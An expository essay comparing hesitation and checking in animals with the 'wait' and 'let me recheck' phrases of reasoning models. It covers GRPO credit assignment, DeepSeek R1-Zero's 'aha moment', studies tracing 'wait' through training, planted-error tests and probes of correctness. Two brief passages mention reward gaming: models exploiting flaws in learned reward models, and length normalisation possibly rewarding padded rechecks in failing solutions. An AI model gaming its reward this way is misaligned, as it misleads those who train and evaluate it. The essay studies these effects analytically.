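Goldsmith and Koriat (2003), in *Dolphins on the witness stand?*, suggested that hesitation could be useful to researchers even if the animal doesn't notice it. Researchers normally infer monitoring from an animal's choice to decline a trial, but that choice also depends on how cautious the animal is and whether it acts on its uncertainty. If hesitation were a reliable measure of confidence, researchers could compare it with the choice. An animal that wavered before its errors but never declined might be monitoring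 its uncertainty without using it to control its choices. Goldsmith and Koriat also proposed changing the reward for accuracy, which should alter how readily an animal declines but not how confident it is.

The proposal depends on hesitation staying the same when the stakes change, but an animal with more to lose might slow down to be careful, even if it is no less certain. Similarly, a reasoning model's written "wait" can reflect both evidence of an error and a general readiness to check.

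### Whether hesitating improves the choice

Murph also made many of his mistakes on hard trials, but he wavered little before them. Sayers and colleagues think this suggests that hesitation is adaptive. Murph may instead have escaped most of the trials on which he wavered, so few of them could end in a wrong answer. Forced trials would show how often he was right after wavering.

Comparing accuracy with and without hesitation can also give the wrong answer, because animals hesitate more on hard trials. Suppose a rat makes 100 easy choices and 100 hard ones, and pausing raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points on both:

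| Choices | With a pause | Correct | Without a pause | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Easy | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| All | 90 | 66 (73%) | 110 | 93 (85%) |

Pausing helps this rat at both levels of difficulty, yet its overall accuracy is about 11 points lower when it pauses, because it pauses more often on hard trials. A comparison can also make pausing look more helpful than it is. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* cites evidence that people who turn their heads back and forth in this way perform better, but careful people might both look more and choose better for other reasons.

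Interfering with the brain doesn't fully settle whether an animal hesitates because it is uncertain. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) damaged the hippocampus in rats that had to keep finding a food reward as its location changed. Rats without the damage looked back and forth more before they had found the reward than afterwards. Rats with the damage chose less accurately, but the hippocampus also stores memories of places, so they may simply have forgotten where the reward was.

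The link between hesitation and a better outcome is easier to see when hesitation leads to an action that can change the outcome. In *Checking behavior in rhesus monkeys is related to anxiety and frontal activity*, Bosc, Bioulac and colleagues (2017) trained two monkeys on a task in which they could check whether a reward was available, and change its availability, as often as they liked before going for it. A more ambiguous visual cue led the monkeys to check. Checking could turn an unrewarded trial into a rewarded one, though the monkeys had learned to use it through training.

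Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues in which chimpanzees chose between two boxes of food. The boxes then turned to show another window, and lenses made the larger reward look smaller or the smaller one look larger. If the new view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before making a final choice. They ignored a partner who pointed to the other box, whereas children in the same position checked again.

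## How do reasoning models come to write "wait" and "let me recheck"?

A model's rechecks could be only a habit, which it could have picked up in two ways. It may have imitated text that contains rechecks, or reinforcement learning may have strengthened rechecks that happened to appear in successful solutions. Developers train reasoning models in both ways, and neither rules out self-monitoring.

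### Imitating text that contains rechecks

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. If "wait" often follows a certain kind of sentence there, the model comes to give it a higher probability after such sentences. People correct themselves on web pages all the time, and many pages now also carry answers written by AI models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers trained R1-Zero's base model only on web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. (A base model is what developers have before they fine-tune or reinforce it.)

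Developers can also fine-tune a model on reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that usually come from another reasoning model. DeepSeek did this for R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Its researchers sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The researchers preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification, and they put it in the first person because users find that more engaging. They warn that the vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and could lead users to trust the model too much.

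The researchers selected solutions by their final answers, so they could easily have kept correct solutions that contained needless rechecks. A model trained on these solutions might have learned when a recheck is needed, or only roughly how often rechecks appear.

### How GRPO assigns credit

The method that DeepSeek used to reinforce R1-Zero is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As described earlier, it gives a whole solution a single advantage:

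advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take the counting problem from the first section, whose answer is 47, with four solutions instead of DeepSeek's 16:

| Solution | What the model writes | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes 25 multiples of 5, then "wait", and corrects it to 20 | 47 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Makes no slip, but writes an idle "wait" | 47 | 1 | +1 |
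| C | Keeps the 25 | 52 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Forgets to subtract the multiples of 15 | 53 | 0 | −1 |

The idle "wait" in B gets the same +1 as the subtraction that made B's answer right and the "wait" in A that caught a slip. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, criticise GRPO for treating all the text in a solution alike, whatever it contributed. Tokens in a correct solution get more credit when correct solutions are rare. If only one solution in 16 is correct, each of its tokens gets about +3.9, including those in any idle rechecks.

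Still, idle rechecks don't have to multiply. In the next group, the idle "wait" may turn up in a wrong solution and get −1. Suppose the model reaches a certain point in its working 1,000 times, writes "wait" on 100 of them and carries straight on in the other 900. If half of the solutions succeed either way, 50 of the waits get +1 and 50 get −1, which cancel out. In general, the average push on the model's score for "wait" at that point is

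*p*(1 − *p*) × (average advantage with "wait" − average advantage without it)

where *p* is the probability of writing the word. The push is positive if "wait" makes success more likely and negative if it makes success less likely. If the word makes no difference, the push is zero. The general proof, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, use in deriving their own algorithm, relies on the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. A reward that doesn't depend on which token the model picks therefore can't, on average, raise one token at the expense of the others.

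If a model already writes idle rechecks and training neither encourages nor discourages them, it will tend to keep writing them. Chance can also change how often it writes them, much as accidental rewards may have shaped the routines of Skinner's pigeons. Kou and colleagues point out that such rituals should be rarer with larger groups, which make the advantages less noisy. GRPO tends to use large groups, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because a solution's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others.

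The formula also treats each point in the working separately, whereas a model generalises. An update that makes "wait" more likely after one line also makes it more likely after similar lines. Suppose that "wait" helps after wrong steps and does nothing after correct ones. If the model has internal information that separates the two, training can make the word more common specifically after wrong steps, which fits the monitoring account. If the model can only go by how hard the problem looks, the word will become more common in hard-looking problems, which fits the cue account. If it has neither kind of information, the word will become more common everywhere. Kou and colleagues make the related point that reinforcement strengthens the link between the marker and the useful move that follows it, not the link between an error and the marker.

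Another feature of GRPO could favour rechecks that never help. The original version divides each solution's influence by its length, as Liu and colleagues note. Each token gets −1/500 in a wrong solution of 500 tokens, but only −1/2,000 in one of 2,000 tokens. Among wrong solutions, training therefore favours the long ones. A model could learn to add rechecks wherever it was likely to fail, because the extra text dilutes the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained a small model without the division by length (and without the division by the standard deviation), its wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. They measured length rather than rechecks, so it is a guess that the bias also produces extra rechecks.

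Developers could instead reward individual steps. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that come after it. This makes the feedback more detailed, but an idle "wait" would still be rewarded for the good steps that followed. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning, including ones that score steps, because it had found that a model can exploit flaws in them during large-scale training.

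### The "aha moment"

In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero had developed reflection by itself during reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence is an intermediate version's attempt to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and expanded. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The researchers called it an aha moment for themselves too. They also reported that the model's use of "wait" rose suddenly at one stage of training, and took this as a distinct change in how it reasoned.

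The example is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks. The algebra printed before the "wait" is correct, and the new attempt begins by squaring both sides again. *DeepSeek-R1* leaves out the lines in between, so a reader can't tell whether the model had made a mistake.

The rise in "wait" is hard to interpret too. Kou and colleagues note that DeepSeek counted reflective words without adjusting for the amount of text. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers were about eight times as long as its base model's, so they could contain many more waits even at a constant rate. A sudden jump in the count probably means the rate rose as well, but the counts alone can't show by how much.

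Some of this behaviour was already present in R1-Zero's base model. Liu and colleagues gave that model 500 maths problems and found that it reflected on its work fairly often. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested reflected too. They counted a response only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and a language model also judged it to be reflective. They left "wait" off their list because it produced too many false positives.

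Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero reflect more often than its base model. But when Liu and colleagues sampled 100 of its responses to each of a set of problems, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it on nearly half of the problems. Reflection could still have helped, because a model may reflect more in solutions that have already gone wrong.

Other experiments suggest how a rare behaviour could become common without the model learning anything new about its errors. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, found that a small Qwen2.5 base model reflected in only 0.6% of its solutions. When they gave it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before the reasoning model wrote "wait", the base model reflected 18.6% of the time. It may have recognised places that called for a check, or it may have continued in the style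 of the text it was given.

Writing "wait" once also makes a model more likely to write it again. Ding and colleagues took 100 solutions in which a small reasoning model had not written "wait" and inserted the word once in each. The model's probability of writing it again rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. Some of the later uses of "wait" in a solution may therefore be there mainly because of the first.

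### Tracing the word through training

Kou and colleagues (October 2026) followed "wait" through the training of many publicly released models. They counted how often each model wrote it per 1,000 tokens, mostly on a standard set of maths problems, and treated anything below 0.05 as near absence. These are some of their results:

| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
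|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement from a base without the word | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement from a base without the word | 71.2% → 79.0% | Under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | Under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement from a base with the word | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
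| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement from a base with the word | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Reinforcement after fine-tuning that added the word | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Reinforcement rarely introduced the word. In 18 runs that started from base models without it, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of them "wait" stayed nearly absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which came from the same base model, reached similar accuracy while writing it thousands of times as often. (Part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's huge gain reflects a prompt format under which the base model did badly.)

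General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B was the exception. It mostly used "wait" to open sentences in which it corrected itself, so reinforcement can make a model start using the word in this way. It still used the word less than a tenth as often as models typically do after fine-tuning on traces, and a larger Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe fell just below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's pretraining, which included extra reasoning and synthetic data, had already made the word available.

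Fine-tuning on reasoning traces was far more effective at getting models to write "wait". Of 14 models whose base versions did not write the word, 13 wrote it after this training. The other began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

OLMo-3 shows more precisely when "wait" becomes common, because the Allen Institute for AI released versions of the model from every stage of training. The word was rare after pretraining and common after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Not all of these early uses were rechecks, as annotators judged only 15 of the 27 they examined to be reflective.

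In models that already used "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on the word's frequency depended on the training recipe. The released recipes for OLMo-3 and Xiaomi's MiMo both made it more common. On one problem that OLMo-3 solved throughout its reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared 10 times at the start, 16 times partway through and 36 times at the end, in solutions of broadly similar length. The early uses opened questions such as "Wait, is that correct?", while some later ones introduced values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

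Kou and colleagues then trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own GRPO recipe, which had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. After 400 steps, their model wrote "wait" 0.81 times as often as the base, compared with 1.58 times for the released run at the same step. Adding a small penalty gave an unclear result. The two recipes differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify what made "wait" more common in the released run. When OLMo-3's developers first fine-tuned the model on traces, reinforcement learning then raised the rate only slightly, from 3.9 to 4.5.

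Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small maths model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO). After 400 steps, the model's accuracy had nearly doubled, but it didn't write "Wait" once in about 3 million tokens.

The formula above suggests that the word may have disappeared because using it lowered the reward in this experiment. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's solutions hit the 3,072-token limit and earned nothing, which would favour shorter solutions with fewer rechecks. But when the researchers raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the word still vanished, even from solutions that finished. They concluded that training had penalised the word itself and not only long solutions. Reinforcement also removed most of the openers from a comparison model whose sentences began with the neutral word "Next", but about 12%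 of them remained, more than for "wait".

Kou and colleagues note several limits to these results. The comparisons between released models are observational, since the models differ in data and recipe as well as in their use of "wait". The 18 runs come from only three families of base model, and each released series is a single training run, so another run with the same recipe might turn out differently. All the reinforcement learning used English maths problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

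### The training record as a reinforcement history

How often a model writes "wait" doesn't show which of the three accounts is right. OLMo-3's rate could have risen because rechecks caught errors that the model had registered, because rechecks helped on problems that looked hard, or because useless rechecks got credit along with useful ones. A low rate is no more informative, since a model could register a likely error and fix it without writing "wait". The accounts predict rechecks in different places, which is why Kou and colleagues also tested models on solutions with planted errors.

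The training record is still valuable, because researchers rarely have anything like it for animals. Crystal and Foote could point to food that monkeys had earned in earlier experiments, but nobody could remove that history and rerun the experiment. With an open model, researchers can find the stage at which a word became common, return to the version before it and change the training. Kou and colleagues did this when they trained the OLMo-3 base model with a different reinforcement learning recipe.

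Even with this record, Kou and colleagues could link the word only to a stage of training, not to particular examples in the data. Many developers also release much less than OLMo-3's did. The traces used to fine-tune QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, are not public, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b without its base model. Researchers studying such models are more like someone who buys an adult monkey and knows little about how it was trained.

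## Do rechecks follow errors more often than correct steps?

OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more than twice as often per token at the end of its reinforcement learning as at the start. Kou and colleagues tested whether these rechecks were related to mistakes by planting errors in partial solutions and comparing how often the model wrote "wait" after an error and after correct steps.

### Planting an error

For each maths problem, the researchers prepared two versions of the beginning of a solution, one with only correct steps and one identical except for a single arithmetic error. The model continued both. A recheck marker such as "wait" within two sentences counted as a hit after the error and as a false alarm after the correct version. If rechecks depended only on the type or length of the problem, they would be equally common after both versions, and d' would be 0.

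The table shows the results for "wait" in the run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the OLMo-3 7B base model:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| z(hit rate) | −0.073 | 0.634 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.845 | −0.662 |
| d' (first z minus second) | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| c (minus half their sum) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

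Kou and colleagues give the final d' as 1.29 because they adjust the rates slightly before converting them. Before training, the model already wrote "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps, and training widened the difference. The results contradicted the researchers' prediction, made before the main run, that false alarms would rise while d' stayed the same, as one would expect if "wait" were becoming a habit.

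Kou and colleagues describe the marker as a more sensitive alarm that also goes off more readily. The second part needs some care, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two bell curves, which shifts when the curves move apart. Measured from the peak of the curve for correct steps, the threshold fell only from 0.85 to 0.66 standard deviations. That accounts for about 0.18 of the 0.45 drop in c, and the rest comes from the higher d'.

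Over the course of training, "wait" became a modestly better guide to errors for someone reading the model's working. If one step in ten were wrong, the chance that a step followed by "wait" was wrong would have risen from 21% at the start of training to 24% at the end. For a step not followed by "wait", the chance would have fallen from 7% to 4%.

The false-alarm rate rose by only about a quarter, although the word became more than twice as common in ordinary solutions. The test records only whether a marker appears at least once, so it misses repetition such as "Wait, wait", which became more common during training. Some of the extra uses may also come later in a solution, for instance after the model has an answer.

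The test has two other limits. First, the model didn't make the planted errors, so it may notice them more easily than its own, which were plausible enough for it to write. Second, a wrong sum is surprising text, and a model might write "wait" because a step is unexpected, whether or not it is wrong. The test has no surprising but correct steps for comparison. Surprise was one of the seven explanations that Basile and colleagues tested in monkeys.

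Kou and colleagues ran the same test on two OLMo-3 "Think" models, which were trained on reasoning traces and preference data before reinforcement learning. The next table includes all recheck markers, even common words such as "but" and "however", so the false-alarm rates are higher than for "wait" alone. Most of the hit and false-alarm rates are calculated back from d' and c.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
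|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reinforcement only | 57% → 78% | 35% → 38% | 0.57 → 1.09 | 0.11 → −0.24 |
| 7B Think | 71% → 76% | 39% → 37% | 0.82 → 1.02 | −0.14 → −0.19 |
| 32B Think | 75% → 68% | 39% → 35% | 0.97 → 0.86 | −0.20 → −0.05 |

Reinforcement learning changed the Think models little. They already separated errors from correct steps fairly well before it began, and the model trained by reinforcement learning alone ended up at about the same level. So a model that learned to recheck largely by imitation can still place its rechecks after errors. The 32B model's criterion rose slightly, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model recheck more readily.

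### When AI judges count revisions

Because counting marker words is crude, many researchers ask another language model to judge which sentences are revisions. Kou and colleagues did this too, and checked the results against human labels. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late stage of its reinforcement learning, without knowing which of the two each sentence came from. They discussed each label until they agreed.

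| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The panel's labels showed revisions becoming more common, but one judge's labels showed their number halving. That judge agreed reasonably well with the panel overall, with a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its mistakes were mostly in the base model's sentences, where it marked revisions that people did not, and this was enough to reverse the trend. The sample is small, and the panel's second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. Still, the result shows that a judge can pass an overall check and be wrong about how a behaviour changes.

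### A million traces

A much larger study, which used an AI judge, reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million reasoning traces at different stages of training. Most came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which worked on maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. Two larger models worked only on the maths problems.

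GPT-4o looked for "reasoning shifts" in the traces. A shift had to include both a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and a change of plan, such as dropping a method or rejecting an earlier result. Shifts are a narrower category than rechecks. In the counting problem from the first section, the needless "let me recheck" would not be a shift, and the correction of 25 to 20 might be too minor to count as one.

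Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all traces. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the figure was 7.6%, and its traces with a shift reached the right answer 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the others. This looks like a sixfold difference, but it mixes three very different tasks. The table gives the results for each task, with approximate counts worked out from the percentages:

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
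|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1,000 (1.2%) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths | 8,500 (2.6%) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 45,800 (14.3%) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 55,300 (7.6%) | 2.6% | 16.4% |
| Without Rush Hour | 9,500 (2.4%) | 15.0% | 27.9% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only about 75 of 320,000 Rush Hour trials, but Rush Hour accounted for 83% of the shifts. Most traces with a shift would therefore almost certainly have failed without one too. When Rush Hour is excluded, traces without a shift were about 1.9 times as accurate as traces with one, down from 6.4 times. The gap hardly changes, from 13.9 to 12.9 percentage points, because Rush Hour lowers both averages.

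Even within one task, a model may shift more on hard problems. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro therefore compared different traces of the same problem in a regression that also adjusted for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. In maths, accuracy was 8.3 points lower in traces with a shift, compared with 18.4 points lower before the adjustment. So over half the raw gap seems to come from differences between problems. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the adjustment reduced the gap from 37.9 points to 8.3, and for Llama 3.1-8B from 17.6 to 5.3.

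The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Separate estimates for maths at lower temperatures range from 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is hard to reconcile with 8.3. The crossword results are even less clear. The adjusted difference was 3.3 points in favour of traces with a shift, but not statistically significant. The raw difference is +10.5 points in one table and −6.2 in another that covers the same number of traces.

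D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to see whether stronger models behave differently. Their main text gives R1's shift rate on maths as no more than 0.25%, but their detailed results list between 188 and 207 shifts in each batch of 4,000 traces, or about 5%, and their summary table gives 4.96%. The higher figure is probably right, since it comes with counts. R1 was correct in 20% of its maths traces with a shift and 54% of those without one.

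That 54% is surprisingly low, because Kou and colleagues found that a smaller model fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored 89.5% on problems from the same benchmark. The maths prompt included an instruction to stay within 750 tokens, and if R1 was given the same limit, it had little room to work. A limit like this also makes solutions with shifts more likely to fail, because a model that starts again halfway through may run out of tokens before it finishes.

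The shifts were not entirely spontaneous either. The maths prompt instructed models to go back over their work if they found an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence beginning with "Wait" for when a check failed. In their survey, Kou and colleagues found that the maths model used "wait" less than once per 100,000 tokens, so its shifts must have relied mainly on other phrases. The study is therefore better evidence about changes of plan in small models than about the use of "wait" by a model like R1.

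### Why rechecked traces should be less accurate

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour and not a mechanism for self-correction. But lower accuracy is also what one should expect from a model that monitors its errors well. Patients who get a second scan are less healthy on average than those who don't, and nobody concludes from this that the scan made them ill or that their doctors ordered it at random.

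Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems and initially gets 400 wrong. It rechecks 60% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones. It corrects a third of the wrong solutions it rechecks and never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| Solutions | Wrong at first | Right at first | Corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecked | 240 | 60 | 80 | 140 of 300 (47%) |
| Not rechecked | 160 | 540 | 0 | 540 of 700 (77%) |

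Rechecking raises this model's overall accuracy from 60% to 68%, yet the solutions it rechecks are still 30 points less accurate than the rest. The model corrects a third of the errors it rechecks, and it would have to correct about 71% to close that gap while rechecking the same solutions. Low accuracy among rechecked solutions therefore doesn't rule out self-monitoring.

Comparing traces of the same problem doesn't avoid this trap. Some attempts at the same problem go wrong, and a good monitor would recheck mainly those. The monitoring account therefore predicts a difference like the 8.3-point one in maths.

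Unstable generation could also explain why answers are less accurate when the model changes its plan. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at the same problem. In 900 of them, it writes coherently, gets the answer right 40% of the time and changes its plan 1% of the time. In the other 100, its text is erratic, and it gets the answer right 10% of the time and changes its plan 20% of the time. Within each group, changes of plan are unrelated to whether the answer is right. But across all 1,000 attempts, the model is right in 19% of those with a change of plan and 38% of those without one. These figures are close to the actual maths results, even though the example assumes no self-monitoring.

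A third possibility is that shifts cause errors, by leading the model away from a good method or using up its tokens. Accuracy at the end of a trace can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show whether the error came before the shift. The test with planted errors is more informative because the researchers put the error there first. The two versions are otherwise identical, so erratic text can't explain why "wait" follows one more often than the other.

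The study's definition of an "Aha!" moment has the same problem. A shift counts only if the model failed the problem at every earlier stage of training and rarely shifted on it. At the current stage, the model's traces with a shift must also be more accurate than its traces overall. Such moments were very rare. But the model in the table above would fail the last condition, even though its rechecks track errors and correct many of them. The rarity of these moments is evidence against the popular idea of sudden, reliable insight, which the researchers set out to test, but it has little bearing on whether rechecks follow errors.

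One of their examples also seems to have been scored incorrectly. The task is to find the smallest sum of the absolute coefficients of a cubic equation satisfied by *x*, given that arccos *x* + arccos 2*x* + arccos 3*x* = π. This equation reduces to 12*x*³ + 14*x*² − 1 = 0, so the answer is 27. The trace with the shift ends in −1/27 but is counted as correct. With only eight attempts per problem at each stage, one such error is enough to create an "Aha!" moment.

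### Uncertainty and a forced second look

If shifts reflect monitoring, one might expect more of them when the model is uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0 if one token is certain, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The researchers averaged entropy over each response and compared traces of the same problem. An increase of one standard deviation in this average roughly doubled the odds of a shift in crosswords and raised them by 19% in Rush Hour, but it lowered them by 42% in maths. Across all three tasks the odds fell by 23%, which was not quite statistically significant.

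These results don't count strongly for or against monitoring. Entropy can be high because the next sentence could be worded in several ways, even when the model assigns high probability to one mathematical result, and it can be near zero when the model writes a wrong sum. The average also includes everything the model wrote after the shift, so entropy just before the shift would be a better measure of what could have prompted it.

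Shifts weren't reliably helpful even at high entropy. In the fifth of maths traces with the highest entropy, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without. In the remaining traces, the gap was 22.9 points. The gap may be smaller at high entropy partly because accuracy was already low there, which left less room for a difference.

The researchers then forced the model to reconsider by querying it again with the same settings and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as about 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right ones became wrong. Its accuracy increased by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and stayed near zero on Rush Hour. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 percentage points on a subset of the maths runs, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.2.

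An outside program triggered this second look, as in budget forcing, so the gain isn't evidence that the model monitors itself. The gain could also come from the extra chance to work on the problem rather than from the doubt expressed in the cue. Prompting a second pass with a neutral sentence would help separate these explanations. The experiment does show that writing "wait" and starting again needn't harm accuracy, even in a model whose own shifts are associated with wrong answers.

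Second attempts were also less accurate when the first had contained a shift. At the highest temperature, Qwen2.5-7B's second attempt was correct 45% of the time if its first had included a shift and 65% of the time if it had not. This gap is easier to explain if the model shifted mainly on problems it found hard than if the shifts alone lowered its accuracy.

Forcing the model to reconsider helped more where entropy had been high. In maths, accuracy rose by 15.4 points in the fifth with the highest entropy and by 5.8 points in the rest. But the high-entropy group had more wrong answers to correct, and a regression that controlled for the first answer showed no clear relationship with entropy across the same runs. A smaller experiment on the final version of the model did show a clear relationship, with each of three wordings of the cue.

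### Before and after the answer becomes likely

Both studies treat all rechecks alike, but a "wait" in the middle of a calculation may do something different from one after the answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 reasoning traces.

Hwang and colleagues began with another case of the accuracy trap. At the start of a new paragraph, R1-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. "Therefore" showed the reverse pattern, with 1.6% in wrong-answer traces and 4.1% in right-answer traces. They suggest that the model uses "Wait" to try to correct a faulty solution, and they don't conclude that the word is harmful.

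Next they cut each trace off at successive points and had the model answer immediately, to track the probability of the correct answer as the reasoning progressed. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability usually rose in one sudden jump. They placed the jump at the point where the average probability rose most from the four steps before to the four steps after. They called a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall.

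If stopped after the jump, the model would already give the correct answer. A recall is therefore usually unnecessary for getting the answer right, though the model may still be checking a doubtful step. Like Call's apes when they looked unnecessarily, the model may check as a precaution because checking takes little effort.

But the correct answer can be unlikely before the jump either because the model has made a mistake or because it hasn't finished the calculation, so a "wait" there isn't necessarily a hit. Even if the word appeared at random, some uses would come before the jump and some after. To show that rechecks follow errors, researchers would have to check whether the steps just before them were wrong.

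In traces that reached the right answer, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as R1-32B, and spread them more widely before the jump in the probability of the correct answer. But a rethink by R1-32B was about four times as likely as one by s1.1-32B to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability. Hwang and colleagues conclude that s1.1-32B had learned the word from its small training set without fully learning when to use it. That fits the habit account better than the monitoring account, at least for this model.

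The difference in timing could have a simpler cause. If a model writes fewer rethinks before a single jump, a larger share of them will fall close to the jump. R1-32B may also be better at maths, which would make any stretch of its reasoning more likely to lead to the answer, whether or not it begins with "wait". Comparing each rethink with an ordinary sentence from the same part of a trace would show how much "wait" adds. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, R1-32B wrote "wait" more often than s1.1-32B, as one would expect from a model that keeps searching when it can't find a solution.

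## Do rechecks draw on a signal inside the model or on the visible text?

When Kou and colleagues planted a wrong sum in a solution, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often than after a correct one. But the sum was visible in the text, so a person or another model could have spotted the mistake too. In Hampton's terms, it was a public cue. Responding to it is useful error detection, but it isn't evidence that the model has a private signal about its own reasoning.

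The same goes for mistakes that a model makes itself. Once it has written that there are 25 multiples of 5 up to 100, the mistake is part of the text that the model draws on for every later token. It can then catch the mistake by rereading, as it could in text written by someone else. A private signal would have to contain information that the text leaves out, for example, that the model gave 20 and 25 almost equal probabilities before it wrote 25.

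"Private" means something slightly different for a model than for a monkey. Anyone with a copy of the model can recompute its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, because they depend only on its weights and the text so far. It is more useful to compare the model with a reader who has the text but not the activations, such as another model of similar ability. If that reader can predict the model's errors and rechecks just as well, we need not suppose that the rechecks depend on anything private.

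Finding a signal inside the model wouldn't show that rechecks draw on it. A model's activations could contain information about its errors that never affects its behavior. Or the model could use that information to decide which questions to decline, but still write "wait" out of habit.

### Information about correctness

Activations contain information about whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in QwQ-32B and five models fine-tuned on R1's solutions. They split each reasoning trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and recorded the activations at the end of each piece that contained an answer. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these activations whether the answer was correct.

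The probes mostly had an AUC above 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One probe had an AUC above 0.9 on competition maths, though the test covered only 104 answers to 25 problems.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to determine when one of the models should stop reasoning. Stopping once the probe estimated a 90% chance that an answer was right cut token use by 19% and left accuracy unchanged at 88.6%. They conclude that reasoning models contain information about correctness but don't use it efficiently.

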